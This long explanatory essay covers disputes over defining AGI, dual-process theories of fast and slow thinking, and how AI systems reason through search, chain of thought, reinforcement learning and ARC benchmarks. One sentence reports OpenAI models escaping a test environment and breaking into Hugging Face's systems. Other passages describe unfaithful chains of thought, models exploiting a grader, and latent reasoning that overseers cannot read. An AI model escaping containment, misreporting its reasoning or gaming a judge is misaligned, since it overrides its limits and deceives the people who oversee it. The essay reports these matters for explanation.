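In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy, because businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that it worked. Astra's launch fits their account well. Siegler observed that day that nothing would change overnight, and that his computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport.

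The argument about slow adoption applies best to changes that need willing customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not have to adopt the models to be affected. Even in ordinary business, adoption may speed up as models improve. Brockman says that Astra can operate almost any software through the same screens that people use (卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*), so companies no longer have to build a special connection for each program. He acknowledges that supervision and security still take time to arrange.

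Dropping the term AGI also seems unlikely to bring more clarity. Altman says that people at OpenAI now talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. But superintelligence has no agreed test either, so people would still disagree about which tasks and comparison groups to use. Companies would also still have reasons to announce milestones. Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but he told Information Age that it is far from meaningless to OpenAI, which he said needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to go public.

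Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask for specific goals. A laboratory that aims to halve the time it takes to diagnose a rare disease can find out whether it has succeeded, even if others keep talking about AGI.

### Blurred edges and different destinations

The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make AGI a useless concept, though critics of the term often argue that it does. Commuters plan around rush hour even though it has no exact start. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. Someone setting out from Boston can choose a route, budget for fuel and book motels before deciding between Oakland and San Jose, and needs an address only toward the end.

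If the comparison is right, the term "AGI" becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, because its vagueness matters more. In 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a book title, every machine was so far from meeting any definition that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. By 2026, those differences determined whether people thought AGI had existed for three years or was still to come.

The term "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. Irving's comparison is a good defense of a vague term, since Oakland and San Jose are close enough that travelers to either can share a car for most of the way from Massachusetts. It doesn't defend an ambiguous term, because a traveler who means the bay area in Tampa, Florida, needs a different route. Some disagreements about AGI are ambiguities of this kind. Ledger, the imaginary system that does most paid work but learns nothing, meets OpenAI's definition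 but is far from meeting Chollet's, and a more exact cut-off for either definition would not bring the two closer together.

A set of levels has more blurred boundaries than a single threshold. Suppose testers compare AI systems with a sample of 50 skilled adults on one task. With a single cut-off at the 50th percentile, chance typically shifts a result near the cut-off by about 7 points in either direction, so the classification of systems between the 43rd and 57th percentiles is in doubt. Morris and colleagues add cut-offs at the 90th and 99th percentiles. Chance shifts results less near the top of the scale, but these two cut-offs still put about 11 more points in doubt, which raises the total from about a seventh of the scale to a quarter.

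A set of levels has more boundaries than a single threshold, so more systems fall close to one, but each mistake usually matters less. A mistake about a system's level moves it up or down one step, while a mistake about a threshold turns "not AGI" into "AGI". Letter grades have the same advantage over pass or fail, since a small marking error is more likely to turn an A into a B than a pass into a fail. The advantage disappears if people attach all the important consequences to one level, because that level then works as a threshold and the other boundaries can still be disputed.

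### Who controls the definition

Aguilera Briones gives up the search for the true meaning of AGI and asks which definition would work best as a public standard. The argument draws partly on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who noticed that people argue endlessly over certain words in politics and art because those words express approval as well as describe things. "Intelligence" seems to be at least partly such a word. If so, new evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument. The reaction to Astra fits that prediction, since critics mostly accepted its test results but disputed what to call them.

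The proposed method is to collect definitions that come from a named author, laboratory or standards body and are precise enough to show what they measure, then sort them by what they count as an achievement. Two definitions that both use the phrase "human level" go into separate groups if one measures work done and the other measures how efficiently a system learns. The next step is to rate each group on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. The aim is to expose hidden choices, such as which people a machine has to beat and under what conditions.

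The second half of the method is an audit of control, which covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change the wording. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm that has to obey it. The standard may be sound, but the public has good reason to want a second opinion.

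In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, chose which test results to publish at the launch, and stands to gain from a favorable verdict. Its president gave that verdict himself, and the company has also used another definition, "generally smarter than humans", without withdrawing the first. The outside testers at ARC Prize checked one kind of ability and declined to call the model AGI. The audit also applies to critics such as Marcus, who helped write the ten tasks, counted how many Astra could do himself, and has a public reputation as a skeptic to protect.

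Aguilera Briones intends the method for institutions that have to use definitions they did not write. A ministry in a country with no leading AI company might receive a contract or a draft law that relies on a definition of AGI settled in California. Aguilera Briones calls the ability to challenge, certify against and revise such an imported definition "definitional sovereignty". Without it, a foreign company could in effect decide when another country's rules begin to apply.

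The method has had little testing beyond Aguilera Briones's own scoring, and Aguilera Briones accepts that it still needs independent users and a check on whether different people would give the same scores. The criteria are not neutral either, because they rest on one view of what the public needs from a definition. The framework does not do very well on its own audit because it has a single author and no outside verification. A well-governed definition could also measure the wrong thing. For example, an international committee with open meetings and regular reviews might choose a test that ignores learning.

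The audit is probably more reliable than the scores. Two people could easily disagree about how well a definition would settle disputes, but they are much less likely to disagree about who wrote it and who is allowed to change it, because that is usually written down.

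## Fast and slow thinking in psychology

Researchers who think AGI requires System 2 took that term from psychology, where its meaning is also disputed. Güss and Powell (2026) rank the theory behind it among the most influential in cognitive psychology, but psychologists have given fast and slow thinking so many names that confusion is common.

### Where the two systems came from

By the late 1990s, psychologists who studied reasoning, learning and social behavior had each come to distinguish two kinds of thinking, often without knowing of one another's work. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) listed a dozen of these theories and called the two kinds System 1 and System 2, neutral labels that Stanovich had introduced in a book the year before. The paper describes System 1 as automatic, largely unconscious, relatively fast and undemanding. It describes System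 2 as controlled, relatively slow and demanding, and acquired through culture and formal teaching.

Stanovich and West used the distinction to explain who gets reasoning problems right. In one problem, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. About 10% of people get this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the two cards named in the rule.

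When Stanovich and West gave 214 students a similar problem about destinations, only 17 solved it. Those who did scored an average of 83 points higher than the rest on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Another version asked which drinkers to check under the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. 143 out of 215 students solved it, and the gap in SAT scores shrank to 36 points. Stanovich and West suggest that both systems lead to the same answer in the beer version, so skill at System 2 thinking matters less. In the destination version they lead to different answers, and students with more analytic ability are more likely to overrule the first answer that occurs to them.

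Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels System 1 and System 2 famous. He assigns 2 + 2 to System 1 and 17 × 24 to System 2, which he distinguishes by its need for attention. His other examples of System 2 include counting the letter "a" on a page, parking in a narrow space and walking faster than feels natural, so System 2 isn't limited to logic and mathematics.

### The bat and the ball

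The best-known example of an intuitive mistake comes from a problem about prices. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) point out in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, so 2x + 100 = 110. The ball therefore costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

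Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but people are tempted to say 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. It covered half the lake on day 47, but people are tempted to say day 24.

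Frederick has several reasons for thinking that the wrong answer comes first. Some people had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out in favor of 5, but nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a problem with harder numbers but no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

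Frederick collected scores from 3,428 people, mostly American undergraduates. The table shows a selection of his results.

| Where people took the test | Average out of 3 | None right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton University | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| University of Toledo | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
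| Everyone in the 35 studies | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

A low score doesn't prove that someone failed to reflect, since the problems also require arithmetic. *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* cites a 2014 study by Baron and colleagues in which problems like Frederick's predicted people's moral preferences no better than similar arithmetic problems without a tempting wrong answer. If the test mainly measured the habit of checking one's intuitions, the problems with tempting answers should have been better predictors.

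Reflection does not always correct the mistake either. Meyer and Frederick revisited the bat-and-ball problem in 2023 with 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants, according to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Many people stuck to their answer of 10 cents even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

### What defines each kind of thinking

As psychologists added more contrasts, the distinction between the two systems became harder to defend. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, cut the list to a few defining features and reclassified the rest as typical correlates, which often accompany one kind of thinking but don't have to. They also replaced the labels System 1 and System 2, which suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems, with the older terms Type 1 and Type 2.

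| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining features** | Autonomous; doesn't require working memory | Requires working memory; allows hypothetical thinking |
| **Typical correlates** | Fast | Slow |
| | Many processes at once | One step at a time |
| | Unconscious | Conscious |
| | Associative | Follows rules |
| | Biased answers | Correct answers |
| | Unrelated to cognitive ability | Related to cognitive ability |

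A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. For example, a literate adult who looks at a billboard can't help reading the words. Type 1 includes instincts, emotional reactions, and skills that have become automatic through practice.

Type 2 thinking depends on what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, gives the example of someone who wants an apple from a tree and imagines knocking it down with a stone, while still believing that the real apple is on the branch. Keeping both situations in mind takes working memory.

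Slowness is therefore only a correlate of Type 2 thinking, because someone who applies a rule quickly and carelessly is still doing Type 2 thinking. Correctness is also only a correlate, because people can deliberately apply the wrong rule, and an experienced sports fan may predict a result well without deliberating.

Evans and Stanovich think Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may replace. They reject the view that both types start together and compete, partly because the faster process would have to wait for the slower one to finish, and because working memory is too limited to use on every decision.

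Their main evidence comes from arguments in which logic conflicts with belief. One such argument is that nothing addictive is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if all addictive things were cigarettes. In experiments from 1983, 71% of people accepted this argument as valid. Only 56% accepted a valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

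This shows that both logic and belief affect people's answers. But as Evans and Stanovich concede, it doesn't show that two kinds of thinking are at work, because a single process could combine both. They give more weight to how people answer when they have to be quick or remember something else at the same time. Under these conditions, people reason less logically and belief influences their answers more. If the conditions only made the task harder, people would guess more, and belief would influence their answers less. Brain scans also show activity in different regions when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief.

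Not everyone thinks this establishes two types of thinking. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on the paper, argues that a model in which reflection sometimes replaces a default answer resembles the single-process theory it opposes. A supporter of that theory could say that people under pressure fall back on easier rules. Evans and Stanovich reply that people can usually explain the reasoning behind a correct answer, but never seem to cite belief bias as their reason for a wrong one.

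### Whether the features go together

In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that the features in such lists do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer later made a similar argument. Six contrasts with two options each allow 64 combinations, but only two of these should occur if there are only two kinds of thinking. Evans and Stanovich call this a straw man because they know of no theory that predicts such a perfect pattern.

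In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh added to the criticism of the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Type 1 processes are supposed to be unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient (requiring little mental effort), and Type 2 processes the opposite. They argued that nobody had tested whether these four features occur together, and that mixed cases are easy to find. For example, a skilled typist starts typing intentionally but doesn't consciously direct each finger.

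The bat-and-ball problem, the standard example of a System 1 mistake, also has one feature from each list. The answer 10 cents is uncontrollable, in that no experiment has made people think of 9 or 11 cents first. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including Evans, Stanovich and Wim De Neys, replied that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking an outdated list, and that a theory of two types needs only one feature to separate them. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, answered that a feature unconnected to anything else predicts nothing. They also quoted recent papers in which the same defenders had described Type 1 thinking as fast and Type 2 as slow.

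Melnikoff and Bargh are right about the reply, but their point is weaker against the 2013 theory, because Evans and Stanovich connect their defining feature to other things. For example, if correct answers to a problem require working memory, giving people a list to remember should make those answers rarer, and that prediction could have failed. The critics have shown that one feature is a poor guide to the others. A slow process may not be conscious, and a process that follows rules may not be slow, so researchers have to check each feature separately. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on later work by De Neys, reaches much the same conclusion.

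### What switches slow thinking on

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges what he calls the exclusivity assumption, that System 1 cannot produce the logical answer when intuition and logic conflict. His example is a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray has 1 red marble out of 10, and the large tray has 9 out of 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. The usual explanation is that comparing the ratios requires System 2.

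De Neys thinks the evidence for exclusivity is weak. Early studies found that time pressure and memory tasks made supposedly deliberate answers less common, but later studies often found little or no effect. A 2019 analysis of many cooperation experiments found that limiting deliberation increased generous choices by only 3.1% on average.

In other experiments, people answer the same question twice, first under a tight deadline while holding something else in memory, then with as much time as they like. Many whose second answer is correct had already given it the first time, so they seem to have had a correct logical intuition.

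Such intuitions are compatible with Evans and Stanovich's definitions, because a rule becomes a Type 1 process with enough practice. A person who has compared thousands of ratios may immediately see that 1 in 10 is a larger ratio than 9 in 100. But these intuitions make a correct answer weak evidence of slow thinking, even on problems that psychologists designed to require it.

De Neys also asks how people know when to start deliberating. If System 1 can produce only the wrong answer, there is no competing answer to signal a problem. If System 2 detects the conflict by working out the right answer, it must already be running, which leaves its start unexplained. De Neys proposes that System 1 produces several intuitions of varying strength. When one is much stronger than the rest, people go with it, and when two are about equally strong, the resulting uncertainty prompts them to deliberate.

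Evans and Stanovich had already given part of an answer. They cite evidence that people are less likely to rethink an intuition that feels right. That feeling might be weak even without a rival answer, for instance if the intuition was slow to arrive. De Neys's argument therefore doesn't rule out every switch to deliberation that works without competing intuitions. The argument does count against any theory in which people start deliberating because they notice a conflict that only deliberation could reveal.

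### Three meanings for machines

Working memory and attention are parts of human psychology, so it isn't obvious what System 2 would be in a machine. *Two of What?* (Gawronski, Sherman and Trope, 2014) separates claims about which inputs lead to which outputs from claims about the process in between. For machines, it helps to divide the process further, which gives three possible meanings of System 2.

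The first meaning is about behavior: a machine has System 2 if it solves problems that human intuition gets wrong, such as the bat and the ball. This is the easiest meaning to test, but a machine or person that had memorized the answer "5 cents" would pass without working anything out. Testers therefore need new problems, and even success on those doesn't reveal how the machine solved them.

The second is computation. A machine has System 2 in this sense if it takes many steps, each of which needs the result of an earlier one. Frederick's example of a task with no intuitive answer is finding the square root of 19,163. One method is to guess, divide 19,163 by the guess, and average the guess and the result to get a better guess. Starting from 100, this gives about 145.8, then 138.6, then 138.43, which is correct to two decimal places. Each step uses the previous guess, so the steps must be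 done in order. Searching a million photographs for a cat takes far more computation, but no photograph's result depends on another's, so a million computers could each check one at the same time.

*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues that human deliberation also works through dependent steps. To multiply 17 by 24, someone might recall that 10 × 24 is 240, hold that in mind, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. Each step is nearly automatic, and working memory carries the results from one to the next. If so, a machine might need only a way to store and reuse intermediate results, not a separate reasoning component. But a calculator that finds square roots by repeatedly improving a guess also takes dependent steps, so it would count as using System 2 if dependent steps were the only requirement.

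In the third meaning, the machine's architecture includes a separate component for deliberation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes one such system, SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"). A fast solver suggests an answer from past experience. A supervising program then uses the solver's confidence, its past record and the time available to decide whether to call a slow solver, which reasons about the problem.

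In one test, SOFAI had to find its way across a grid with hidden penalties. Its average penalty was 156, compared with 208 for the slow solver alone and 622 for the fast solver alone, and it took 42% of the slow solver's time. With experience, it relied more on the fast solver, much as people rely more on fast thinking when they practice a skill. SOFAI's designers answered De Neys's question about the switch for their system by writing an explicit rule for calling the slow solver. In planning problems, the supervisor simulates the proposed plan to see whether it reaches the goal. This can be much easier than finding a plan, just as adding $1.10 and 10 cents is easier than solving the bat-and-ball problem.

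A machine can have System 2 in one of these senses but not in another. A language model that solves unfamiliar puzzles by writing out its steps could qualify by its behavior and computation without having a separate component for deliberation. Anyone who says that AGI needs System 2 therefore has to say which sense they mean.

A common complaint is that "System 2" has come to mean whatever AI cannot yet do. For example, people use slow thinking to work through the possible replies to a chess move. Machines have been better than people at chess for decades, but few skeptics accept this as proof that machines have System 2. The complaint applies most to the behavioral meaning, because a skeptic can respond to each success by choosing harder problems. Choosing the kinds of problem and the pass mark in advance would prevent that. The other two meanings are harder to change, because whether a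 machine takes dependent steps or has a separate deliberate component doesn't depend on which problems it has solved.

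## How AI systems reason slowly, and what they gain from it

In AI, slow reasoning means using extra computation on intermediate steps before answering, whether or not those steps resemble human thought. Most systems that do this have System 2 in the computational sense, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. Few of them have a separate component for deliberation.

### Search guided by a fast network

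A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, so no computer can examine every way a game might go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used fast neural networks to choose which possibilities to examine more closely. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated who was winning. DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time.

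Each network gives its answer in a single fast step. The search then plays out thousands of imaginary continuations. In a slightly simplified form, its rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result in the simulations so far, P is the policy network's preference for it, N is how often the search has already tried it, and c is a constant.

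Suppose c is 1 and two moves have each averaged 0.5. The policy network gives the first a preference of 0.5, and the search has tried it nine times, so it scores 0.55. The second has a preference of 0.2, but the search has tried it once, so it scores 0.6 and gets the next simulation. The network's preferences matter most at the start, and the results of the simulations gradually outweigh them.

Search made the program much stronger. In 2017, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, which is also used for chess players. With a gap of that size, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

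Search can also improve the network that guides it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this expert iteration and compare it to how people's intuitions improve after they think a problem through. The search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learns to imitate them, which makes the next search stronger. Starting with no knowledge of strategy, their program learned the board game Hex well enough to beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion.

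Board games suit this method because their rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. The method is less suited to tasks like writing a letter of condolence, which have no list of legal moves and no final score.

### Chain of thought

A language model can work through intermediate steps in almost any subject by writing them down, much as a person multiplying 17 by 24 keeps the partial results in mind. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain gives it more total computation, and each step can use what the model has already written. This helps because a fixed network is limited in what it can compute in one pass.

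In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed Google's PaLM model eight examples before each question from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. PaLM got 18% of the questions right when the examples gave only the answers, and 57% when they also showed the working.

The extra computation alone did not explain the gain. When a model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no chain of thought. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that examples weren't essential. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

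Around the same time, researchers found that language models made the same mistakes people often make on psychologists' trick questions. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) describes experiments by Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski on ten generations of OpenAI's models. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 10 days, and the model has to say how long the patch took to cover half the lake. The intuitive answer is 5 days, but the correct answer is 9. The earliest models could hardly understand such questions. GPT-3 understood them well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer about 80% of the time, and it gave the correct one less than 5% of the time.

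When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3 always wrote out its steps. Its accuracy rose to about 30% and its intuitive mistakes fell to about 25%. GPT-4 got nearly 80% right with a chain of thought, compared with under 40% for people.

The newer models also beat people when the researchers stopped the models from writing out steps. Kosinski takes this as evidence that the models' intuitions may be better than ours, which would fit De Neys's finding that some people get such problems right immediately. Another explanation is that the puzzles are famous and the models were trained on many versions of them. New numbers and wording prevent a model from repeating an old answer, but it could still recognize the type of trick.

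A chain of thought can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when A was wrong, and the plausible reasons they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern.

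### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Early chains of thought imitated the explanations people write. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens the steps that lead to right answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school math students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. The score kept rising with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training method.

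The Chinese company DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental model called R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary language model that had seen no special examples of reasoning. The training repeats a short loop:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task.
2. It writes a group of attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
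3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.
4. The training compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group, and makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

The comparison uses the formula

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 out of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. On a harder problem, where only one attempt is correct, that attempt gets 3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be hard enough but not too hard.

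R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its earlier work without being shown how. Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the version meant for the public, on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek later trained smaller, faster models on R1's answers.

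DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning because R1-Zero might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. But a program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

Another doubt is whether this training adds any new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after it. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both were given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

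That is still a large gain for anyone who can't check hundreds of answers. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to the newest models. Nobody has shown that an untrained model could have proved the Riemann hypothesis with enough attempts.

### Several attempts at one answer

A model can also use extra computation to solve the same problem repeatedly. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had PaLM write 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 57% to 74%. In OpenAI's tests, o1's score on the AIME rose from 74% with one attempt to 83% with the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000.

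Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a yes-or-no question. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, as it might be on a trick question, voting lowers the model's accuracy to 16%.

With a reliable checker, a model needs only one correct answer among several attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 83%. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can therefore benefit from a model that usually fails.

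### How long to think

A system that can reason for longer also needs a way to determine when to stop. Reasoning models mostly learn this in training, and many let the user choose a level of effort. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a cruder method, adding the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to check its work. Its score on the AIME rose from 50% to 57%. But scores typically level off as models think for longer, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

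In SOFAI, the system with separate fast and slow solvers, a supervising program called a metacognitive controller decides when to use the slow solver. It first checks the fast solver's answer. If that check doesn't settle whether to use the slow solver, and a partly correct answer might be good enough, the controller compares the slow solver's expected gain with the resources it would use, as *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* explains.

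On the grid task, the controller divides the time the slow solver usually takes for a move by the time remaining, then applies an adjustment learned from experience. It calls the slow solver if the expected improvement is greater than this ratio. Without the adjustment, suppose slow thinking would take 2 seconds and improve the expected result by 0.3. With 10 seconds left, the ratio is 0.2, so the controller calls the slow solver. With 5 seconds left, the ratio is 0.4, so it keeps the fast answer.

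After every 25 routes, the controller also reviews some recent ones. It goes back to the point where the fast solver first chose a move and works out how the slow solver would have done from there. If the slow solver would have done better, the controller calls it more readily in future. After about 150 routes, the fast solver was making most of the moves.

A separate controller makes it easier to see why the system switched to slow thinking. But the controller bases its estimates on earlier problems of the same kind, so it would have little evidence to use for a new kind of problem, where slow thinking is probably most useful.

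### Reasoning without written steps

Slow reasoning doesn't have to produce readable text. Before choosing each word, a language model represents information as lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the last hidden state back into the model as its next input instead of turning it into a word. The model can then keep several possible next steps open rather than committing to one with each word.

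On logic puzzles that required searching through many connections, a small model got 97% right with hidden reasoning and 78% with written steps. On school mathematics, it got 34% right with hidden reasoning and 43% with written steps. Hidden reasoning also poses a safety problem, because people can't read the steps to look for mistakes or bad intentions.

### Chollet's measure and the first ARC test

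The AIME and GSM8K test skills that a model can practice on thousands of similar problems. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, wanted a test on which such practice would not help. In simplified form, *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as the average, over a range of tasks, of

D / (P + E)

where D is how far the task goes beyond what the system has seen, P is the relevant knowledge it started with and E is the relevant experience it has had since. If two systems reach the same skill at a task with a D of 0.6, and P + E is 0.3 for one and 1.2 for the other, their scores are 2 and 0.5. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can calculate. The formula is therefore a guide to designing tests, and can't be used to score a real system directly.

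His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first into the second, for instance by dropping every object to the bottom. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet limited P by using only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and limited E by giving very few examples. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

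Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. In December of that year, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, which scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained the preview on most of the public practice puzzles, and the version it released in April 2025 scored only 53% at medium effort. Even so, reasoning models had made more progress in a few months than earlier language models had in the previous four years.

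By then, ARC Prize had found that a program could solve a large share of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute force, trying huge numbers of possible rules, and had concluded that those puzzles revealed little about general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) later confirmed the problem with a tiny network that trained only on ARC data and can't do anything else, yet solved about 76% of the public puzzles. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one chip.

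### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A puzzle might combine several rules, or include a key showing which color to give a shape based on its number of holes. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle without training, and at least two solved it. Cognizant's small network solved only about 17% of the puzzles.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
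|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Systems that run offline on limited hardware also caught up. The winning score in ARC Prize's annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

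*ARC Prize 2025* highlights refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, tests it on the example grids and uses the errors to improve it. The grids act as a checker, much as the rules do in Go.

It also argues that AI reasoning still depends on how well a model's knowledge covers the subject. The competition's 2025 winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. A person who solves ARC-AGI-2 after a few minutes' introduction has much less experience (E), at least if we count only experience with similar puzzles. The scores therefore show that models have acquired the skill, but are weaker evidence that they did so efficiently.

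### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. The Decoder reports that at launch the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

Some of the later progress came from changes to the harness rather than the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only 7.8%. OpenAI was puzzled, because Sol had solved an old problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol no longer had its reasons for earlier actions when it chose the next one.

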